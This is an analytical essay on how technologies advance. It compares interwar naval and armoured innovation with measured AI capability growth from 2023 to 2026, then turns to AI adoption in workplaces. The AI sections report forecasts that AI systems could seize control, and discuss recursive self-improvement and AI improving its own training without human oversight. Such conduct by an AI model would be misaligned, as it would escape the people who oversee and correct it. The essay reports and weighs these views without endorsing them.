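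His main case is British armour. Britain had introduced the tank in 1916, and both its army and Germany's developed new kinds of armoured warfare between the wars. The Germans put infantry, artillery and anti-tank guns on wheels or tracks so they could fight alongside the tanks. The British built armoured brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with very little help. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, these brigades repeatedly charged into German anti-tank guns. In one three-day offensive in June 1941, the British lost about 90 tanks, roughly half of those committed.

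Kuo chose a harmful case to show that harm can happen, so the case doesn't show how often it does. Britain also had other problems in the desert, including unreliable tanks. But the case is a serious objection to a simple claim about speed, because British armour was early and bold but lacked a reliable way of finding out that tanks needed support from other arms.

The US Navy avoided the mistake Kuo describes, partly because it was cautious. It kept treating the battleship as the core of the fleet until the war and added carriers to a force that could still fight without them. Kuo's theory fits the Royal Navy less well. By the late 1930s Britain had to prepare to fight Germany, Italy and Japan at once, the kind of overstretch he describes, yet its navy kept its old capabilities and did not gamble on carriers.

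### Geography and money

Britain's choices look more sensible given where it expected to fight. In the North Sea and the Mediterranean, its carriers would often be within reach of large numbers of land-based bombers, which fighters had little chance of stopping before radar. British designers therefore gave the carriers they ordered in the late 1930s an armoured deck and hangar, and accepted a much smaller air group, of 36 aircraft in each of the first ships. In January 1941 one of these carriers, HMS *Illustrious*, survived at least six bomb hits off Malta. The Americans and Japanese planned for the Pacific, where land bases were far apart and a fleet had to bring its own aircraft.

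Money mattered too, although all three navies faced smaller budgets and arms treaties after the First World War (Hone and Mandeles, *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies*, 1987). Britain's early start left it with six fairly small carriers by 1930, which took up about 115,000 of the 135,000 tons the Washington Treaty allowed. The treaty let Britain replace the earliest ones, but its governments did not pay for replacements until the mid-1930s. The United States and Japan started later, and each converted two very large hulls that the treaty would otherwise have made them scrap.

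RAF control may even have been good for Britain as a whole. The Air Ministry spent its limited money on fighters and radar that helped to defeat the German air force in 1940. Losing that fight would have harmed Britain far more than having poor torpedo planes.

Japan is the best evidence against the argument that Britain fell behind for lack of money. It had a smaller economy than Britain and a treaty allowance only 60% as large, and British instructors had taught its naval pilots in the early 1920s, yet it still overtook Britain. But Japan's success doesn't rule out geography as an explanation, because the two navies that controlled their own aircraft were also the two that planned for a Pacific war. With only three navies to compare, nobody can fully separate the effects of geography and control over aircraft.

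The barrier is the clearest evidence of a difference in learning. It cost little, used none of the treaty allowance and would have sped up landings in any sea. Britain had faced the same landing problem since 1918. Distance and budgets don't easily explain why it was slow to adopt a barrier, but the delay makes much more sense if no single organization was responsible for the ship, the aircraft and the deck routine. Habits within individual firms slowed the makers of chip-making aligners, whereas the obstacle here was the division between two services.

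Production and pilot training mattered in the war as well as learning. Japan had excellent carriers and crews in 1941 but trained too few pilots to replace its losses, while the United States completed 17 large new carriers during the war. After 1945 money mattered even more. British engineers and officers developed the angled deck, the steam catapult and an optical landing aid, which Hone and Friedman identify in *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier* as the three inventions that made the modern carrier possible. Faster and heavier jets had made the American practice of parking aircraft on the deck dangerous, since a landing aircraft that missed the wires might jump the barrier and hit the parked ones. With an angled deck, the pilot could fly off and try again. The US Navy quickly adopted all three inventions, although by 1946 the bureau, the War College and the General Board,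 a panel of senior officers that reviewed ship designs, had lost much of their prewar role in innovation. The US Navy gained more from the inventions than Britain did because it could afford the large ships and aircraft to use them.

### The claim that survives

Among rivals with similar needs and enough money, the advantage seems to go to the organization that tests a new technology repeatedly under realistic conditions, has the authority to change equipment, training and routines together in response, and keeps its older capabilities until the tests justify giving them up. Speed of adoption is the wrong measure, since Britain adopted both carriers and tanks early. In peacetime this advantage can last a decade or more, but in a long war it shrinks as rivals copy one another and industrial output matters more.

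This claim is narrower than Ding's, which is that nations gain most by spreading a technology widely. A navy with a handful of carriers can learn faster than its rivals without spreading anything through the economy. The evidence for the narrower claim is strongest in the American and British record between 1922 and 1941. Even there, geography probably explains part of the difference in air group size, and learning explains the difference in landing methods better.

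## AI capability from 2023 to 2026: jump or faster trend

Aircraft carriers improved by small steps, and the abrupt change was in how navies used them. With artificial intelligence (AI), much of the argument is over whether performance itself has changed abruptly. The systems in question are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI released GPT-4, the strongest model of its time, in March 2023. By late 2026, some of the field's closest observers believed that progress had recently doubled in speed. The available measures support a faster trend much more strongly than a jump in performance, but they have serious gaps.

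### Chess and image recognition

The AI Impacts study of technological jumps counted only jumps that put a technology at least ten years ahead of its trend, and neither of the two AI trends it included had one. Chess programs improved so smoothly that Grace describes a 2008 point four years ahead of the trend as eye-catching.

The other trend was image recognition. In 2012 a program called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest to label photographs, with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet was a neural network, which learns from examples what to look for, and researchers soon gave up their earlier hand-designed methods. This was a severe break in know-how, but performance jumped only a few years ahead of the previous trend, which was itself very short. Grace points out that two trends are too few to show whether AI behaves like other technologies. Both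 also predate the language models that people now argue about.

### One scale for many tests

Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark rarely gives a long trend, because models usually reach the top of it within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. Epoch therefore combines more than fifty benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

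score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Many models have been tested on several benchmarks, so Epoch can estimate all three values together and compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

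Before April 2024 the best score rose by about 8 points a year, by Epoch's estimate. The largest step of 2024 came that September, when OpenAI released o1-mini with a score of 136.6, less than three months (0.23 years) after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The years-of-progress measure gives

(136.6 − 130) / 8 − 0.23 ≈ 0.6 years

Epoch's 90% range for o1-mini's score is 133 to 138, so the jump equals between 0.1 and 0.8 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the earlier rate were 6 points a year, Epoch's figure for models without the "reasoning" training that o1-mini had, the jump would equal about 0.9 years. It would equal ten years only if the earlier rate had been about 0.65 points a year, less than a tenth of Epoch's estimate for the overall trend.

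No step from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached the ten-year bar on Globaia's scale, although Globaia describes Fable 5.2's arrival as a jump. GPT-4 scores 122 and Fable 5.2 scores 174 in November 2026, a gain of 52 points in three years and eight months. That equals 6.5 years of progress at the old rate, so a single model would have fallen short even if it had accounted for the whole gain.

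Another weakness of the ten-year bar is that a steep earlier trend makes it hard to reach, as it did for Concorde. At 8 points a year, a ten-year jump means 80 points, far more than the index has risen since GPT-4. The calculation shows that no model stood far outside the trend, but not that the trend itself was ordinary.

### The change of pace in 2024

The trend became steeper. Epoch dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score rose by about 15 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before. Around that time, developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

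Epoch also fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Progress on three of the four measures had sped up since 2023. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted those three best. The reasoning models started somewhat above the others and then improved two to three times as fast.

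On this account, AI capability made a small jump and its rate of progress rose sharply. Gaining 15 points a year instead of 8 adds 14 points over two years, which equals 1.75 years of progress at the old rate and is about three times the September 2024 jump. This makes AI unusual, because in Grace's data on other technologies, a sharp change of rate nearly always came with a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the old rate.

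It is less certain how much progress accelerated than whether it did. The slow early rate depends partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch warns are very uncertain. Epoch also calls a single breakpoint a simplification, since a real acceleration may be more gradual.

*General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI, raises the more basic objection that equal steps on the index may not be equal gains in ability. IQ has the same problem, since the step from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. If a point above 130 on the index stood for half as much ability as a point below it, the 15 points a year after 2024 would equal about 7.5 of the earlier ones, and the acceleration would disappear. Nobody can rule this out from benchmark scores alone, so a second measure in more natural units is useful.

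### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how many hours skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which it has a 50% success rate. The horizons below are rounded figures from the newsletter Understanding AI, and the last column is calculated from them and the release dates.

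| Model | Released | Time horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After revising its tasks in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. Epoch finds a 40% acceleration in this series too, in October 2024, so the speed-up does not depend entirely on the scale of the index.

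Individual steps were again modest. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. That put it five months ahead of the trend if the horizon normally doubles every seven months, or about two months ahead if it doubles every 129 days.

In April 2026 the best model's horizon was roughly 17 hours, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It had too few tasks long enough to find where the best models start to fail. A model released since then could be well ahead of the trend without METR's measurements showing it.

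*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revised figures, argued that the fast pace was probably temporary and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been putting a rapidly growing share of their computing budget into reinforcement learning, and a share can't keep growing quickly once it is large.

### Scores that rose from almost nothing

Scores on two benchmarks rose so fast that they look like the clearest jumps. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *OpenAI's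 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7%, up from a best score of about 0.5% in March. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with different software around the model, including features that OpenAI had designed.

The years-of-progress measure doesn't work for these results because it divides the gain by the earlier rate of progress, which is close to zero here. Designers of hard benchmarks choose problems that current models fail, so earlier models would have scored close to zero. Dividing by such a small rate gives almost any number of years.

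The S-shaped curve can also make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a model starts at 5% and its capability rises steadily by one unit (with a = 1) every two months. Its scores would be 5%, 13%, 28%, 51%, 74%, 89%, 96% and 98%. This would take fourteen months, as long as the rise on Tier 4, so the start and end of the Tier 4 record fit steady progress as well as they fit a sudden advance.

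### Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff

Writers on AI argued about future jumps long before these tests existed. They use the word "takeoff" for the change from AI about as capable as people to AI far beyond them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expected it to be sudden. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he compared an AI that improves its own design to a nuclear pile. The reaction in a pile dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, and grows by itself if each causes more than one. An AI's improvement would likewise grow by itself if each improvement led to more than one further improvement.

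Yudkowsky also drew on human evolution to argue that a fairly small change in design may have enormous effects. Only humans build rockets, yet their brains are broadly similar in structure to those of chimpanzees and just three or four times as large.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued for continuous but fast growth in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, someone will have built a slightly worse one with nearly as large an effect, because many people are trying. He answered the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution had not been selecting for science and technology, so it had left large gains in those abilities still to be made, whereas AI developers aim directly at useful abilities and leave fewer such gains. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first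 doubled in a single year. Both would be much faster than current growth, which takes more than twenty years to double output.

Most of the historical record supports Christiano's view, since most of the jumps Grace found were in features that people cared less about. Several of the exceptions involved a threshold, such as the range an aircraft needed to cross the Atlantic. The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on whether AI has such a threshold.

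The most plausible candidate is the point at which AI research no longer needs people. Suppose people still do a share h of the work at their old speed, and AI does the rest k times faster. The work as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

If AI works a thousand times faster than people, the work as a whole goes about 2 times faster when people still do half of it, 10 when they do a tenth, 91 when they do a hundredth, and 1,000 when they do none. Automation could advance steadily and still deliver most of the speed-up at the end. In practice, AI would not be a thousand times faster at everything, because experiments take time on computers that are in short supply. The evidence to look for is therefore how much of the work has been automated and how much faster that has made it.

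### AI in AI research

The most detailed public figures on automation come from Anthropic, which divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task and had its own model, Claude, rate how much of each Claude did. By Globaia's account, Claude "led" 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, meaning that it took a general request and did most of the task before a person approved the result. It fully automated none of the work. Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time.

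A share of tasks doesn't translate directly into speed. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate the speedup from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced per day, which in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2021 to 2024 level. Kwa (2026) concluded that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done, assuming the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Some of his colleagues disagreed. METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's own report on the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with vague questions, which earlier METR research had found people answer poorly.

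Much stronger evidence came on November 5, 2026, when Tom Cunningham and three colleagues at METR published an assessment of Anthropic's pace, after eleven weeks with its internal data, unreleased models and staff. They found that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Globaia gives the two rates as about 15 and 29 points a year. Cunningham and his colleagues judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors).

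This is another change of rate rather than a jump. A year at 29 points instead of 15 leaves Anthropic

29 / 15 − 1 ≈ 0.9 years

ahead of its old trend, spread over several models.

Part of the acceleration may still be a single step. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview, released in the spring of 2026, was 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was one point above that line. Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could show one step at Mythos and no other change, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. METR had access to them, which is the main reason its estimate exceeds the acceleration of 1.7 that Anthropic published with an earlier model. Adding other laboratories' models lowers the acceleration to 1.4. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, some of its later progress was catching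 up.

Cunningham and colleagues were confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to build the models, had not caused the acceleration. Their best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Staff told them that AI mostly assisted researchers and that its fully autonomous contributions were still minor. In informal polls, staff estimated their own speed-up at up to twelvefold, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

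Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's other reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real gains. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the cuts as a way to avoid giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. That dependence is less worrying because METR's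 conclusion was not reassuring. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration.

Anthropic and some of METR's staff disagreed about whether the company had crossed a threshold in its safety rules for AI that dramatically accelerates research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it probably had. A few days after METR's assessment, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz rejects that decision. He concedes that METR's figure applies to a newer internal model, but considers the two close in ability. The disagreement is partly about the rule itself, since a company can double its pace of research for a year without showing that any one model caused it.

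The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends mislead. In data from OpenAI and Google on their employees' work with AI, the tasks models could finish were far shorter than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI's figure for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks needing answers a computer can mark, which favours neat problems. This is a good reason not to read a 17-hour horizon as 17 hours of ordinary work. His evidence conflicts less with METR's finding about Anthropic, which covered only well-specified tasks, and he uses little Anthropic data because the company has published less than OpenAI.

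### Forecasts after November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the *AI 2027* scenario, put METR's estimate into its model on November 10. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of its six authors had given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance. All six now expected an AI that matches the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

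Globaia's summary gives two readings of the data. If the speed-up happened once and the pace now holds, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures model projects four to five years' worth, with some chance of much more. Three writers at the publication Scheme noted that a one-time jump fits the data as well as a feedback loop does. They suggested that one larger training run might have caused the jump, and in that case estimated that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would arrive around 2030.

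Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board, was among the most alarmed. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thought AI systems might seize control within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Mother Jones describes such short forecasts as outliers even among people who fear this outcome. Christiano's alarm is compatible with his 2018 argument, since a continuous curve can still rise faster than anyone can respond. As the curve gets steeper, the difference between his view and Yudkowsky's matters less to people who must prepare.

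### Tests for a change of regime

Masoud Makrehchi, a computer engineer, proposed five tests for whether AI has left the normal pattern of technological change. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, would look for evidence of a break in these places:

1. Simple trends stop predicting performance, abruptly and across many domains.
2. AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight.
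3. Harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it.
4. Computing power, energy and data stop limiting progress.
5. Change overwhelms labour markets, schools and law within months, where normally they would adapt within years.

Only the first, second and fourth tests concern the technology's performance. By late 2026, the result on the first was mixed. Straight lines predicted the Epoch index well for a year or more at a time, but the slope changed in 2024 and, at Anthropic, probably again in late 2025. Forecasters missed the second change badly, though their forecasts did not fail abruptly across many domains. AI had not met the second test, because people still directed and approved the work. On the fourth, Cunningham and colleagues saw no strong limit on progress over the following twelve months, but they had changed their view several times during the assessment and were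 not confident in it.

Makrehchi attached no numbers to the tests, so two people can apply them to the same facts and disagree. The second test is also oddly strict, because a company could double its speed every year and still not meet it if a person approved each result.

The forecasts allow a more exact test. Anthropic's index rose about 15 points a year on the old trend. If the speed-up was a one-time change, the index should gain about 30 points in 2027. If it is a feedback loop, the index should gain 60 to 75 points, equal to four to five years of progress at the old rate. The two could be told apart from the scores by the end of that year, provided the benchmarks were still hard enough to measure the gain.

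## AI in workplaces: who gains and how fast

The effect of AI on jobs and firms depends on how people use it, and its use has spread unevenly. In 2026 some software companies wrote very little code by hand, while nearly four in five American firms reported no use of AI at all. If AI follows the path of the electric motor, most of the economic gains are still years or decades away. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument that it will, but critics dispute almost every step of it.

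### The case for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that its economic effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply small effects. In a talk of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into four stages and gives each an example, a measure and some limits on its speed.

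| Stage | Example | Measure | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | Code editor with AI | Studies of how much it helps users | Reliability, the last details of a product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps | Surveys | Learning time, safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws, customs |

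A new method is not yet a product. A model that passes the bar exam can answer bar exam questions, which lawyers seldom have to do. A product also has to be reliable over a whole job. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it finishes a job of twenty steps without a mistake in only

0.95^20 ≈ 36% of attempts

People then need time to learn how to use the product. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used AI infrequently, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The corresponding gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which means that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours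 when people used it:

0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125%

3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%

The last stage depends on other people changing too. Employers may have to redesign jobs, professions revise their standards, and legislatures amend the law. Narayanan compares this with the electrification of factories, where the gains came from rearranging the work. Safety concerns also slow adoption, because organizations want evidence from minor tasks before they hand over important ones. Slow adoption can in turn hold back the technology. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades.

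In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that an AI system cannot escape these limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside the system. They also warn against confusing a product's release with its spread. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently only 200 million a year later. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

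They accept that AI feels faster than earlier technologies, and they think the feeling has a real cause. In the 1990s, high prices and slow connections kept many people from using the internet much, so they learned gradually as it improved. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide immediately whether to use it. The roboticist Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, likewise attributes many wrong predictions to people jumping between time scales, such as those of new research and ordinary use.

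### What would prove it wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor expect models to keep improving, so they say that neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about their argument. They do predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Computers beat people at chess because they calculate faster, but Narayanan and Kapoor think good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

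*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, claims that both predictions are failing. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public and were about 20% behind "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. If the institute's trend continues, the models would match superforecasters by mid-2027. Matching individual superforecasters would not refute a prediction about teams, but the gap is now small enough that the prediction could fail within a few years.

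The evidence on persuasion is weaker. The reply cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its debate opponents, usually argued more persuasively than people did. The participants lost nothing by changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind, because persuading someone to accept a claim is much easier than persuading them to harm themselves.

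The clearest test of the normal-technology view is how soon "strong AGI" arrives. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint statement in Asterisk by Kapoor, Narayanan and three of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, faster and more cheaply. They agree that the normal-technology view will have failed if someone develops and deploys such a system within a decade. The three forecasters' median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

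Both sides also agreed that AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. The steep rise in scores during 2026 therefore doesn't show which side is right. The two views will be hard to test soon because they predict much the same workplaces for several years. Evidence could come earlier if AI systems begin to improve themselves without people, which Narayanan and Kapoor say would make their view more likely to be wrong. Such self-improvement had not happened by late 2026.

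### The critics

The 2026 reply accepts that workplaces may change slowly, and its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But the reply argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and reveals little about the technology. A machine that can do people's thinking for them could be unlike anything before it, even if offices took thirty years to reorganize around it.

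This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it doesn't address the forecast of slow economic change. The same reply makes two better arguments against that forecast. The first is that the personal computer is a poor comparison because AI is much more like search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades. The second is that surveys of adults miss the AI that companies build into their own systems, and probably the heaviest users.

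The reply also cites software. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI products still needed large amounts of hand-written code. A year later, according to the reply, AI had written about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This is strong evidence that one trade can change quickly, but software developers are an unusually favourable case. They can test AI's work by running it, they already know how to handle new software, and no licensing body has to approve the change.

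*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the *AI 2027* forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that it faces strict speed limits. Some who think adoption is fast cite high rates of use in risky professions such as medicine. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that most of this use is routine. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% used a chatbot as a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This is good evidence that adoption can look deeper than it is, although figures for 2024 are of little use for judging the tools of 2026.

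Some critics, including the journalist Derek Thompson, accept the economic argument and reject the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan report in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that Thompson finds the American economy consistent with an ordinary general-purpose technology. Growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and pay have risen even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. Thompson still wants extraordinary regulation because of the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow adoption process that companies face, so their argument about speed applies better to AI's benefits than to its misuse.

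### AI as a way of organizing people

In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi describe language models as a social technology, a systematic means of reorganizing relationships among people. Markets and bureaucracies are earlier examples. Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to treat large models as independent agents in the making.

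A language model learns from text that millions of people wrote, so its users depend on those people even though they seem to be dealing only with a machine. A junior lawyer who asks a model for a draft lease, for example, gets the combined work of many lawyers she will never meet, and she no longer needs to ask the senior colleague down the hall. A count of AI users would include her but would not show this change in whom she depends on.

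If Farrell and Shalizi are right, AI can take over some of the coordination that Richard Nelson's "social technologies" provide. Their account helps explain why the effects vary so much between offices with the same software. They do not forecast how fast this will happen, because they think nobody can predict the consequences and that researchers should map them as they happen. Their account also fits a chatbot better than an agent that works alone for hours. We cannot tell how much of a job a model can do just from knowing that it learned from human writing.

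### What firms report

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, 6 percentage points a year, half of all firms would use AI in roughly five more years. The bureau broadened its question in late 2025, so the new figures aren't directly comparable with the old series, which stood at around 10%.

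The share of firms using AI doesn't show how many workers use it, because most firms are small and a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts an email with AI or the whole company relies on it. By this measure, AI is spreading faster than electric motors did in factories, but the motor figures measured power capacity, which gives much more weight to heavy use.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over several steps), up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profit before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

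The profit figure could stay flat even if AI were producing gains. A company that reported some effect in 2025 would give the same answer in 2026 even if the effect had doubled. Gains may also arrive late, as they did in factories, or go to customers through lower prices. The survey relies on managers' judgements. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so its flat figure is more credible than a rising one would be. Still, the survey is evidence against the idea that wider use of agents quickly brings profits to most firms that try them.

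### Software developers

Programming offers the best evidence on skills because researchers can count code, finished tasks and published programs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies gave a randomly chosen group an AI tool that suggests code. That group completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most.

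In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial covered 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each. The sample was small, and AI tools have improved greatly since. When METR tried to repeat the trial, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks they most wanted help with, which would make the measured benefit too small.

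More code does not necessarily mean more software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes work by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Part of the gap is what one would expect if AI sped up only the coding. Let c be the share of the work behind a release that is coding. Coding that goes 2.8 times as fast then raises releases by a factor of

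1 / ((1 − c) + c / 2.8)

This equals 1.3 when c is about 0.36. The two results are therefore consistent if coding takes a little over a third of the work, and testing, review and deciding what to build take the rest. The calculation is only rough, because the larger code count may also include wordier code.

Extra code can slow later work too. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that did not. Projects with Cursor produced much more at first, but the gain faded. Their code stayed more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic checkers, and the researchers found that this contributed to the slowdown.

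So the skill losing value is writing routine code from a clear description. Developers still need to know what to ask for, recognize a bad answer and understand how the whole system fits together. Narayanan predicts that most work will become specifying tasks and controlling AI in this way. For experienced developers, the change seems mostly competence-enhancing, despite METR's early result. It is closer to competence-destroying for people whose main qualification was the ability to write simple programs.

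Other occupations have moved less. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised people to stop training as radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, and their forecasts apparently aren't based on any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, an abrupt advance on one task need not make the profession obsolete.

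### Entrants and incumbents

New companies took the lead in programming tools from Microsoft, a well-placed incumbent. Microsoft owns GitHub, where many developers already stored their code, and launched an AI assistant there in 2021. By 2026, engineers' favourite tools were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, according to the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. All three came from companies founded in 2015 or later. Microsoft had the customers and distribution, and it used OpenAI's models, so lack of access to the technology doesn't explain why it lost the lead.

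A bank or an insurer that adopts AI still has its licences, customers and records, which a newcomer with the same model lacks. These are what Rothaermel and Hill call specialized complementary assets, which tend to protect incumbents. The large companies in McKinsey's survey fit this pattern, since they were expanding their use of agents quickly. There is no sign so far that AI has let new firms displace established ones across many industries.

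### Young workers

The most worrying evidence concerns people starting their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford first published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in 2025, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age. They also compared workers within the same firm, to avoid mistaking one company's bad year for an effect of AI.

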